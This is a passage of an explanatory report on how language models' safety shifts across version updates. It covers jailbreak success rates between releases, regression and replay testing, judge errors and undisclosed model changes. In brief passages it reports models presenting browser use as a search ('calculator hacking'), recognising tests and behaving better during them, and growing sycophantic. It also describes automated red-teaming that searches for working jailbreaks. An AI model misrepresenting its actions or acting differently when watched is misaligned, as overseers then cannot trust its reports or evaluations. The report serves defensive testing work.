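*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. GPT-4 also answered fewer sensitive questions, replying helpfully to only 5 per cent by June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8 per cent, according to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse, although some headlines had announced that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

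In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the popular reading of the paper, that GPT-4 had become less capable. They distinguished a model's capability, which it acquires in a long and expensive first round of training, from its behaviour, which developers regularly alter by fine-tuning. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers, 500 of them, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". They also criticised the paper's programming test, which checked whether code ran but not whether it was correct, and marked the newer GPT-4 down for adding text around its code.

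Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's scores of 84.0 and 51.1 per cent come from this balanced test. A model that gave the same answer every time would score 50 per cent, so the March version must have done more than answer "prime" every time. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, which removes roughly 19 in 20 of the composites in the range. The revised paper kept these numbers, including even numbers, which the March GPT-4 could correctly reject at once. The model probably recognised easy composites and guessed at hard ones.

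The main objection still holds after this correction. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the June GPT-4 did not follow that request, and its average reply fell from 638.3 characters to 3.9. Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent and the June version 51.0. Most of the drop in score therefore came from the June version skipping steps it may still have been able to perform.

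The distinction between capability and behaviour is less reassuring for safety, because refusal is itself a behaviour. A model that stops refusing can become more dangerous with no change in its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about ordinary products, which can break when a model's behaviour shifts even if its capabilities are intact.

Some apparent drift is only noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the 2023 versions contradicted themselves 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time when asked the same question again. It also describes a more recent safety study, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

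### A point release that lost ground

In 2026, a group independent of Anthropic tested three of the company's models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. The group tried each request on each model with two kinds of automated attack. One kind, search, revises its wording over several tries, and the other makes a single attempt at persuasion. Of the 15,652 attacks on each model, 5.76 per cent succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 2.72 per cent against Fable 5, but 8.19 per cent succeeded against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was a point release, a minor upgrade that a deployer might adopt without much testing.

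An automated scorer picked out the apparent successes, and a panel of five advanced models judged each one. The group counted an attack as successful if at least four of the five agreed. The most lenient model confirmed 66.5 per cent of the cases and the strictest 20.0 per cent, but Fable 5 came out safest whether the group required one vote or all five. The order of the other two depended on the threshold, with Opus 4.8 doing worst when one or two votes were enough. The panel never saw attacks that the scorer had missed, so the true success rates are probably somewhat higher.

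A more serious weakness, which the group acknowledges, is that it attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer model than the one it used against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Some of the increase may therefore come from a better attacker. The group gives three reasons to think that this does not explain all of it. First, the two attacking models are similar in size and both derive from Alibaba's Qwen. Second, the success rate of search attacks involving child safety fell from 10.17 per cent for Fable 5 to 5.49 per cent for Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker should not make a model look safer. Third, the overall increase was concentrated in persuasion, where the rate rose from 0.42 to 7.63 per cent. The third reason is weaker, because a single attempt at persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the matter, but the group has not done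 so. It considers the direction of the change better supported than its size.

The models also differed in how often they answered at all. An empty reply can't be harmful, so the headline rate is the product of two quantities:

attack success rate = share of attempts answered × success rate among answered attempts

| Model | Attempts answered | Success when answered, search | Success when answered, persuasion |
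|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 10.13% | 3.07% |
| Fable 5 | 56.1% | 9.74% | 0.69% |
| Fable 5.1 | 76.4% | 12.07% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 left almost half of the attempts unanswered. When it answered, search attacks succeeded about as often as they did against Opus 4.8, so most of its apparent advantage against search came from not answering. Persuasion attacks, however, succeeded much more often against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, even among the attempts that each model answered. With both kinds of attack combined, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was three times the rate against Fable 5 across all attempts and about 2.2 times as high among answered ones.

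Refusing to answer does protect against this attack, but a model that refuses too readily may also turn away nurses and security engineers with legitimate questions. A developer who corrects this will tend to raise the attack success rate, even if the model's judgement is as good as before. A deployer who sees the rate rise after an update therefore needs to know whether the model is simply answering more requests or has become worse at judging which ones to answer. The group tested the models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product, which would probably have stopped some of the attacks.

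### Newer models that refuse less

Human raters found a similar pattern in an earlier generation of models. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to four models and later to their successors. Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored its harmfulness on a five-point scale, producing 82,256 ratings. Attack success rates for Claude rose from under 3 per cent with Sonnet 3.5 to between 19 and 20 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, they rose from 4.3 to 26.2 per cent on text prompts and from 6.7 to 27.4 per cent on prompts with images. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often.

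The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its summary gives an overall rise of 8 per cent for GPT and a fall of 4 per cent on text prompts, but the separate rates show GPT's text rate rising from 4.3 to 26.2 per cent. The summary and the separate rates both show that GPT and Claude became easier to attack and that Pixtral, from the French developer Mistral, became harder. For Alibaba's Qwen, the summary reports a modest improvement, but the separate rates hardly change. The study is therefore evidence of the direction of change for GPT, Claude and Pixtral, but only weak evidence of anything more detailed.

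Despite these shifts, Claude remained the safest family and Pixtral the most vulnerable. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which tested the four newer models in English and Spanish, also reports that the families ranked in the same order as in the previous generation. It found that the prompt accounted for more of the variation in results than the model did. A different set of prompts could therefore give a noticeably different picture of the same update.

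### One family over four generations

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma family. He used software to develop a new set of attacks against each model rather than reusing a fixed list. The software started from 400 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, a public benchmark, and kept the most successful attack of each type. Mitra repeated this three times per model with different random seeds and used a small language model to judge whether each reply was harmful.

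The average success rate was 21.3 per cent for Gemma 1, 19.0 per cent for Gemma 2, 33.7 per cent for Gemma 3 and 12.3 per cent for Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was also the weakest when Mitra used the 400 original requests without developing them further, at 11.3 per cent compared with about 5 per cent for each of the others. This makes it less likely that the increase for Gemma 3 resulted only from how the software searched.

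Three runs per model are too few to establish the result statistically. All three Gemma 3 runs had higher success rates than all three Gemma 2 runs, but six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Two of these separate the results perfectly, one in each direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. An earlier version of the paper claimed much stronger significance because of a programming error, and Mitra has withdrawn the claim. The models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effects of safety training from those of size.

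The small model used as the judge is another source of doubt. When a larger model reviewed 46 replies that the judge had labelled harmful, it labelled 34 of them harmful. Mitra's first version counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success, which put the success rate for Gemma 3 at 68.7 per cent instead of 33.7. The order of the four generations was the same under both definitions.

The averages also hide large changes in which attacks worked on each model. Attacks related to cybercrime succeeded 47.2 per cent of the time on Gemma 2, 83.3 per cent on Gemma 3 and 1.9 per cent on Gemma 4. The figures for misinformation were 16.7, 79.6 and 52.8 per cent. A deployer moving from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4 would have got a model that was safer on average but much more likely to produce misinformation when attacked, although Gemma 4's misinformation figure varied a lot between runs.

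Few attacks worked on more than one generation. When Mitra replayed the attacks developed against one Gemma model on another, between 1.4 and 7.9 per cent produced harmful replies. Most of the attacks seem to have been fitted to one model. Fixes to old weaknesses would not by themselves explain the result, because newer attacks did just as badly on older models, including the fairly vulnerable Gemma 1.

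Retraining can change which jailbreaks work on a model even when its overall safety changes little. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared which prompts broke which models. The correlation between the weaknesses of two models trained by the same recipe averaged about 0.81. When the researchers kept the training run fixed but changed the safety data, the correlation was about 0.26 lower. A developer who changes the safety data between versions is therefore likely to get a partly new set of weaknesses.

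### Evidence of improvement

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *JailMeter*. They applied 11 published attack methods to 60 harmful questions and tested four Llama and eight GPT models. Success rates generally fell in newer models, and the trend was clearest within a single family. Their judge counted an attack as successful only if the reply fully answered the original harmful question, which excludes replies that sound cooperative but contain nothing useful.

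The newer models may look safer than they are because of how Huang and colleagues prepared the attacks. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, both now old, for the methods that had to be tuned on a model. Mitra's replays suggest that attacks fitted to one model often fail on another regardless of how safe it is. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect the age of the attacks, and measuring how much would require fresh attacks on each model.

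A broader survey, *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), offers mixed evidence that newer models are safer. *SoK* tested ten models with 13 attack methods. The average success rate was 59.2 per cent against GPT-3.5-Turbo, released in 2023, but only 16.8 per cent against o1-mini, which OpenAI released a year later. Among Alibaba's models, however, the average rose from 35.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-Max to 61.8 per cent for the later Qwen3-235B, and one method's success rate rose from zero to 95 per cent. These models differ in size and purpose as well as age, and most of the survey compares models from different companies, so it is weak evidence of the effect of any particular update.

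The code that models write provides a useful check because it can be insecure even when nobody attacks the model. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, followed seven families through three stages each. They gave 32 models 119 programming tasks, collected 100 answers to each, and ran every program twice, once to see whether it worked and once on input designed to expose a security weakness. The prompts did not mention security. From the results they calculated a gap:

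gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

In every family, the newest flagship model wrote more programs that were both working and secure than the first had. On a single attempt, the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure still ranged from 13 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap can be misleading on its own. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of working programs rose from 69 to 94 per cent and the share of secure ones rose by about as much, so the gap barely changed even though the code had become considerably safer.

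Despite this general improvement, some of the newest models reintroduced old mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smaller model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 most troublesome weakness types. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated integer overflow, an error in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made this error more often than any of the other newest models. One mistake seems to have come from greater sophistication, as several new flagships replaced a plain text search with a more powerful kind of pattern matching that an attacker can overload.

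Santos de Moura and colleagues took the results for four of the oldest models from earlier work, and some families switched to models that reason before answering, so not every difference comes from security training. The benchmark may also have been in the newest models' training data. Cannavale and colleagues had earlier found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama. Santos de Moura and colleagues, whose sample included five other open-weight families, found no general disadvantage for open models.

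### Whether the findings conflict

The percentages from different studies can't be compared directly because judging methods differ in what they count as a successful attack. Huang and colleagues ran several published methods on the same 330 replies, of which people had labelled about 22 per cent as successful attacks. Their accuracy figures imply that one method would have reported a rate of about 92 per cent and another about 8 per cent. An apparent increase between two studies could easily come from a change of judging method.

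The directions are easier to reconcile, because a model family can improve over several years and still have a bad release. Gemma's attack success rate was 21.3 per cent in the first generation, 33.7 in the third and 12.3 in the fourth. Huang and colleagues looked for a trend across many models, whereas Mitra and the group that tested Anthropic's models compared successive versions. The code study did both and found a broad improvement with individual reversals. This is probably the best description of the evidence as a whole, though it is better supported for code than for resistance to attack.

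Ford and colleagues found more successful attacks on newer GPT models, while Huang and colleagues found fewer. Old prompts cannot easily explain the increase, because they should make newer models look safer. The decline in outright refusals may explain part of it, and so may the different judges. Ford and colleagues counted replies that people rated harmful, and a reply can be harmful without fully answering the question. The disagreement remains unresolved because nobody has run both sets of prompts on the same models with the same judge.

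For someone deciding whether to install an update, the size of the reversals matters more than the long-run trend. A deployer who replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3 would have faced a success rate 14.7 points higher on Mitra's test, and Gemma 4's later improvement would not have helped until the deployer upgraded again.

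## Testing again after an update

A deployer can find out whether a release has regressed only by testing that release. Results for the previous version are a weak guide. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of black-box testing can certify how a model will behave after further training changes its weights.

### Why an old pass does not carry forward

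The proof uses two definitions. Let O be a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input *x* and an answer *y* that the model should never give to it. A model *f* with weights θ is *statically aligned* if it gives none of the forbidden answers:

f(x; θ) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

The second definition adds one step of training on a set of examples V. The step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss L, a measure of the model's errors on those examples:

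θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

Here α is the size of the step. The model is *robustly aligned* for V if it still gives no forbidden answer after the step, whatever the value of α. Real updates usually take many steps, so a model that fails this test has little chance of staying safe through a real update.

Under mild conditions, static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and no black-box evaluation can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited questions. The conditions exclude special cases, such as a model that already answers every example in V perfectly and so learns nothing from the step. The theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, even if every example in V is harmless.

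A model needs testing again after an update because two models can answer identically and still respond differently to the same training. For example, take two small models that each multiply their input by two weights, which are 1 and 4 in the first model and 2 and 2 in the second. Both models multiply any input by 4, so no test of their answers before training could tell them apart. Each then gets one training step of size 0.1 on an example in which the right answer for an input of 1 is 3. If the loss is half the squared error, the first model's answer for that input drops from 4 to 2.34, while the second's drops from 4 to 3.24.

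The theorem shows that fragile models can exist, but not that ordinary models are fragile. Bakman and colleagues deliberately built fragile versions of two small models. After one training step on 32 harmless examples, the original Llama model's share of safe replies to a set of harmful requests fell from 97.5 to 97.3 per cent, while the fragile version's fell from 95.4 to 8.5 per cent. The original Mistral model's share fell from 85.2 to 80.9 per cent. When the training step used mathematics problems instead, 92.3 per cent of the fragile Llama's replies were still safe. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that standard training commonly produces such models.

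The result rules out certifying a future version from the present version's answers, but a tester can still test the updated version directly. The evidence from that test applies until the next change.

### Choosing cases and running both versions

Retesting has five steps: choose the cases, run the old and new versions on them, judge the outputs, compare the results and decide whether to adopt the update.

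Some of the test cases should stay the same from one update to the next, and testers call this fixed set a regression suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact suite that covers a product's core tasks and its past failures. The deployer reruns it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of search results or much of the document collection changes. The new version may word its answers differently, but it must not introduce factual errors, weaken refusals or leak more private data. For the online shop's assistant, the suite would include the requests that once led it to reveal strangers' addresses.

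Past failures make good test cases because they come from real use. After a model built for long tasks caused incidents inside OpenAI, the company turned the failures it had observed into adversarial tests. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in use.

A fixed suite mostly finds problems that someone has already thought of, so testers also need new cases. Rerunning only the cases most likely to break would save effort, but nobody has a dependable way to pick them. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates to small open-weight models and tried to predict which correct answers would become wrong. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, measures of how far the update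 had shifted the model's probabilities more often improved the predictions. No signal was best for every update, and most of them require access to a model's internal values, which users of a commercial API lack. The study covered exam questions and programming but not refusals, where its signals might do better or worse.

The tester should run the old and new versions at about the same time, with the same system prompt, filters, tools and settings, and through the complete product if she can. Otherwise she can't tell whether a difference comes from the new model or from another change. If the old version is no longer available, she has to rely on its saved outputs.

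She should also run each case more than once, because some will change from pass to fail with no update at all. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, or when the server processes a request alongside different ones, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) tested successive versions of two models on 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. A single run per question missed 42 per cent of the questions on which performance had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of those on which it had not. As a simple precaution, she can first run the old version twice and count how many cases change.

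### Why averages mislead

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 safety cases on both versions and each version fails 30. The scores are identical, but the individual results look like this:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 950 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 20 | 10 |

The update repaired 20 cases and broke 20 others. Sheng and Lu define the *negative flip rate* as the share of cases the old version passed that the new one fails:

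negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ cases the old version passed = 20 ÷ 970 ≈ 2.1%

Opposing changes of this kind are common. The newer Llama model in Cacioli's study scored 1.6 points higher overall than its predecessor. Among the questions that were neither too easy nor too hard to show a change, it was reliably better on 34 per cent and worse on 28 per cent.

The standard way to compare two versions on the same cases is McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the cases on which the versions agree. If *b* is the number of negative flips and *c* the number of repairs, the test statistic is:

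(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If the update has made no overall difference, each flip is equally likely to be negative or a repair. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend an exact version of the test, which calculates the probability of getting at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* fair coin tosses, where *b* is the number of negative flips and *c* the number of repairs. With 30 negative flips and 10 repairs, that probability is about 0.1 per cent, so chance is a poor explanation and the update has probably made the system worse.

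With 20 flips in each direction, the statistic is zero and the exact test gives a probability of 56 per cent. The test detects no change because it measures only the net difference. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes the test, in a worked example, as checking whether a change fixes more cases than it breaks. That is the right check for the average failure rate, but the shop also needs to know whether the 20 newly broken cases give away home addresses while the 20 repaired ones involved rude language.

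A tester therefore has to examine each negative flip. She can rerun each one several times to discard the random ones, then sort the rest by subject and severity. If two runs of the old version also differ by about 20 cases in each direction, the update may have changed nothing. If 15 of the 20 flips persist and concern addresses, she has found a regression that neither the average nor McNemar's test would have shown.

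### How many cases are enough

Failures of a good safeguard are rare, so it takes many cases to notice that they have become more common. Suppose the old version fails 1 per cent of the time (*p₁*) and the tester wants to detect a rise to 2 per cent (*p₂*). If each version answers its own separate set of cases, the number needed per version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

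The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is about 2,300 cases per version. With only 500 per version, the tester would detect the doubling roughly one time in four.

Testing both versions on the same cases, called pairing, removes the variation that comes from some cases being harder than others. If 1.5 per cent of cases became failures and 0.5 per cent became passes, a tester would need about 1,600 cases instead of 2,300. The reduction is larger when failures are common. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, two versions each answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on a tenth of them, and pairing cuts the variance of the difference to a fifth.

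They also recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip, since these lengthen the test without helping to detect a change. They report that they could cut one large exam almost in half while keeping most of the useful questions. This advice is riskier for a safety suite, because a case that every version has passed may concern the most serious harm, and a deployer would want to know at once if it failed.

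A perfect score also doesn't show that a system never fails. A system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would still pass 300 independent cases in a row about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. After zero failures in 300 cases, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For *n* cases without a failure, the limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, so she needs about 30,000 to support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000. Three hundred variations on ten prompts provide much less evidence than 300 separate cases, because a model that refuses one variation will often refuse the others. The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, so a failure rate measured on attacks can't be taken as the rate for ordinary customers' requests.

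### Deciding what blocks an update

A tester who sees the results before choosing a threshold may be tempted to choose one that the update passes. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that deployers write down their requirements first, in three parts. *Production contracts* set measurable limits on the model's behavior in a particular product. A *risk-category suite* groups the test cases by what could go wrong and scores each group separately. A *compatibility gate* compares each score with its limit, and any violation holds the update back for review.

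One example is an assistant that writes code for a company's servers. The contract might require over 95 per cent of the assistant's database code to pass the tests, all of its structured output to follow the specified format, and no security violations. Because each requirement applies separately, a better score on database code could not make up for a security failure, whereas it could if the scores were averaged.

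A requirement that violations never happen is hard to turn into a threshold, because no finite test can establish it. The release rule therefore has to set the number of test cases as well as the number of failures allowed. Suppose it allows no failures in 300 cases. A version with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would still pass about 5 per cent of the time. But the rule would also block a version with a rate of only 0.1 per cent about 26 per cent of the time, even if the version it was replacing was no better. Adding cases makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, unless the rule allows a few failures.

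Chishti and colleagues ran a small trial of the framework, putting 25 prompts to seven Claude models by hand through the public website, with three to five runs each. Code for logins and databases held up fairly well across versions, but structured output often changed. For example, one model wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data that a program would not be set up to handle. These faults could break a product even if the answers were otherwise correct. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security check the next. Chishti and colleagues take this as a sign of a silent change, but with so few runs, ordinary variation is at least as plausible an explanation.

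The trial therefore supports scoring categories separately, but it does not show that gates prevent harm. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and they leave open how to measure a suite's coverage and how many runs are enough.

A gate can block an update only for problems its test suite measures. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would have passed a gate made from the company's existing launch tests, because none of them covered sycophancy. A gate also works only if the deployer controls when the update arrives. If she uses an alias, the developer may replace the model before she has run any tests, and she can then use the results only to decide whether to switch back.

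### Replaying past conversations

Replay testing runs the new version on past conversations, because cases that testers write by hand can differ a good deal from what people type. The tester removes identifying details from a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new version write the next reply. A grading model then counts known kinds of failure, and a separate search looks for new ones. After the release, the same grading model can examine real traffic to check whether the test predicted the failures correctly.

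Williams, Sheahan and colleagues evaluated the method at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For one of these, GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use, though the forecasts included an improvement to the software made after the release.

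In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7 of the 13. Replay's estimates of how often failures would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were no better on average than simply assuming that every failure would remain as common as in the previous release. Many rates hardly changed, which favoured that assumption. Among the 11 failures whose rates did change substantially, the replay forecast was closer than the assumption for eight. This advantage matters because deployers mainly want warning of such changes, but it rests on few cases, and OpenAI was testing its own method on its own products.

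The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even so, in a retrospective check, replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

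Tools make a faithful copy harder to build. A replayed conversation must not issue a refund or delete a file a second time, so the tester needs a substitute for each tool. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judging model was then shown a real session and an imitation and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the imitation only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, once the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it had stood then, past tool responses and read-only versions of outside services.

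Replay also helps when models recognise tests and behave better during them. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4 per cent of real ones and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9 per cent of those in each conventional test set. A model that can spot a test when asked does not necessarily act on it, but OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. After an update, a model's score may improve because the new version is better at recognising tests, even if it treats customers no differently. A tester should therefore be suspicious when a new version does better on the conventional suite but not on replayed conversations.

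Replaying old conversations can't replace deliberate attacks, partly because it can't reliably detect rare failures. OpenAI says its replays cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. Old conversations also contain few examples of what people will try once the product has a new tool.

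An outsider without access to a company's conversations can replay public ones instead, but the results are less accurate. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Replaying the public conversations correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but not enough to decide a close comparison.

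### Fresh attacks and a shared benchmark

Attacks become outdated faster than ordinary test cases. Few of the attacks that Mitra developed against one generation of Gemma worked on another. A deployer who reruns only old jailbreaks could therefore conclude that an update is safe when it has merely changed which attacks work.

Automated red-teaming, in which software writes attacks and revises them based on the model's replies, can produce a new set of attacks for each version. For a fair comparison, testers should use the same attacking software, harmful goals and number of tries on both versions, and repeat the whole search several times. It was hard to tell how much of the rise for Fable 5.1 was real because the attacker had changed. Testers can add the new attacks that succeed to the regression suite.

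The number of tries matters because each one gives an attacker another chance to succeed. If each try has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The success rate per attempt can therefore be much lower than the success rate per persistent attacker, even for the same system.

A deployer can also turn to a benchmark that someone else maintains. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe one from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI. It has 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime and privacy. Each system receives every request first in plain form and then disguised by known jailbreak techniques. The main result is the *resilience gap*:

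resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

Across eight open-weight systems, unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent to 18.65 per cent under attack, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. Three systems appeared safer under attack, but Maple and colleagues can't yet say whether those systems resisted the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or gave replies that the judge could not decode. So a smaller gap after an update doesn't necessarily mean the system has become safer.

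Anyone comparing versions has to use the same edition of the benchmark for both. An earlier edition reported an average gap of 19.8 points, but it used different systems, requests, attacks and judges, so its results aren't directly comparable. The published grades are also too coarse for comparing versions. A system earns "Good" if its rate of unsafe replies is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system, so an update could more than double the rate, from 0.6 to 1.4 times the reference, without changing the grade. The benchmark also covers only single text messages, so it would miss a weakness that depends on a tool or a long conversation.

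MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret, partly to stop developers from training their models to pass. This also means a deployer can't simply run the benchmark herself after each update. She can protect her own test suite in a similar way by never sharing some of its cases with the developer. Suppose the old version failed 5 per cent of both the shared and the hidden cases. If the new version fails 1 per cent of the shared cases but still fails 5 per cent of the hidden ones, the developer has probably fitted the model to the shared cases.

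### When the judge is wrong

Most of these methods rely on software to identify harmful replies, and that software makes many mistakes on replies to jailbreaks. When Maple and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels, it missed 16.4 per cent of the harmful replies and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. The human labels are also imperfect. Nine people agreed well on the first 40 replies, but only one person labelled the remaining 819.

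The tester can't use these error rates to correct the benchmark's results. A judge that flagged 37.9 per cent of safe replies would have reported at least 37.9 per cent of all replies as unsafe, but the reported rate under attack was 18.65 per cent. The judge's false-positive rate must therefore have been lower on the benchmark than on the labelled sample, by an unknown amount.

When the same judge scores both versions, its errors cancel out only if it makes the same errors on each, and an update can change a model's style as well as its safety. Suppose each version gives 10 harmful replies in 1,000, and the judge catches 8 of them both times. It wrongly flags 2 per cent of the old version's safe replies but 5 per cent of the new version's, because the new one explains its refusals at greater length. The tester will count about 28 failures for the old version and about 58 for the new one.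 McNemar's test would show a significant deterioration, even though both versions gave the same number of harmful replies.

Human reviewers should check the negative flips, which are the cases that the old version passed and the new one failed, before anyone accepts or rejects an update because of them. The reviewers should not know which version wrote which reply. They also need to read a random sample of the cases that both versions passed, since a judge that misses harmful replies will have passed some real regressions by mistake.

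## Detecting changes that were not announced

A deployer can retest after an update only if she knows about it. Some changes are not made public, so she has to detect them from outside. The basic method is to send the system the same inputs repeatedly and check whether the outputs still follow the same pattern. Researchers have made this cheap enough to do every hour, although a deployer learns less from an alarm than she would like.

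### What providers disclose

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates seven hosts and nine developers that sell access to their own models. Its questions cover whether customers can stay on a fixed version, whether public notes record changes, and whether an outsider can trace a published safety test to the version in service. The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Small differences in score mean little because one person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence behind each score but did not rate the companies independently. The scores cover only what is public, and a company may keep better records internally.

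All nine developers offer model names that contain a version or date, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. Eight keep a changelog, and two flag changes that affect safety. Seven also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses. A researcher who tests a model through the API therefore can't be sure that her results apply to the chatbot of the same name.

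The chain of custody from the tested model to the released one was incomplete at every company. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names the exact snapshot it evaluated. Even so, some of Anthropic's figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not explain how these names correspond to gpt-5-2025-08-07, a snapshot offered in its API.

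No company gives outsiders a way to link a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it. The response usually includes a model name, but the provider supplies that name, and outsiders can't check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it match the ones evaluated.

A model's name is not enough to identify it. DeepSeek, for example, kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten releases. It listed these releases in its public notes, so a careful customer could work out which model she had used on a given day. But an old safety test of "deepseek-chat" that gave no date or version would not show which of those models had been tested.

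One host, Replicate, already offers a stronger link. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files that changes if any file changes. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so an evaluator who records the hash can later return to the same version. She still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash describes. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies. They also propose rules for when a change should require disclosure, which the section "Independent audits and the updates that require a new one" discusses.

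### Comparing samples of text

Without a link of this kind, an outsider can still compare how two systems behave. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets of observations come from the same source. One set comes from a reference and the other from the API under test. The reference can be the original weights running on the tester's own machine if the model is open-weight, or the same API at an earlier date if it is closed.

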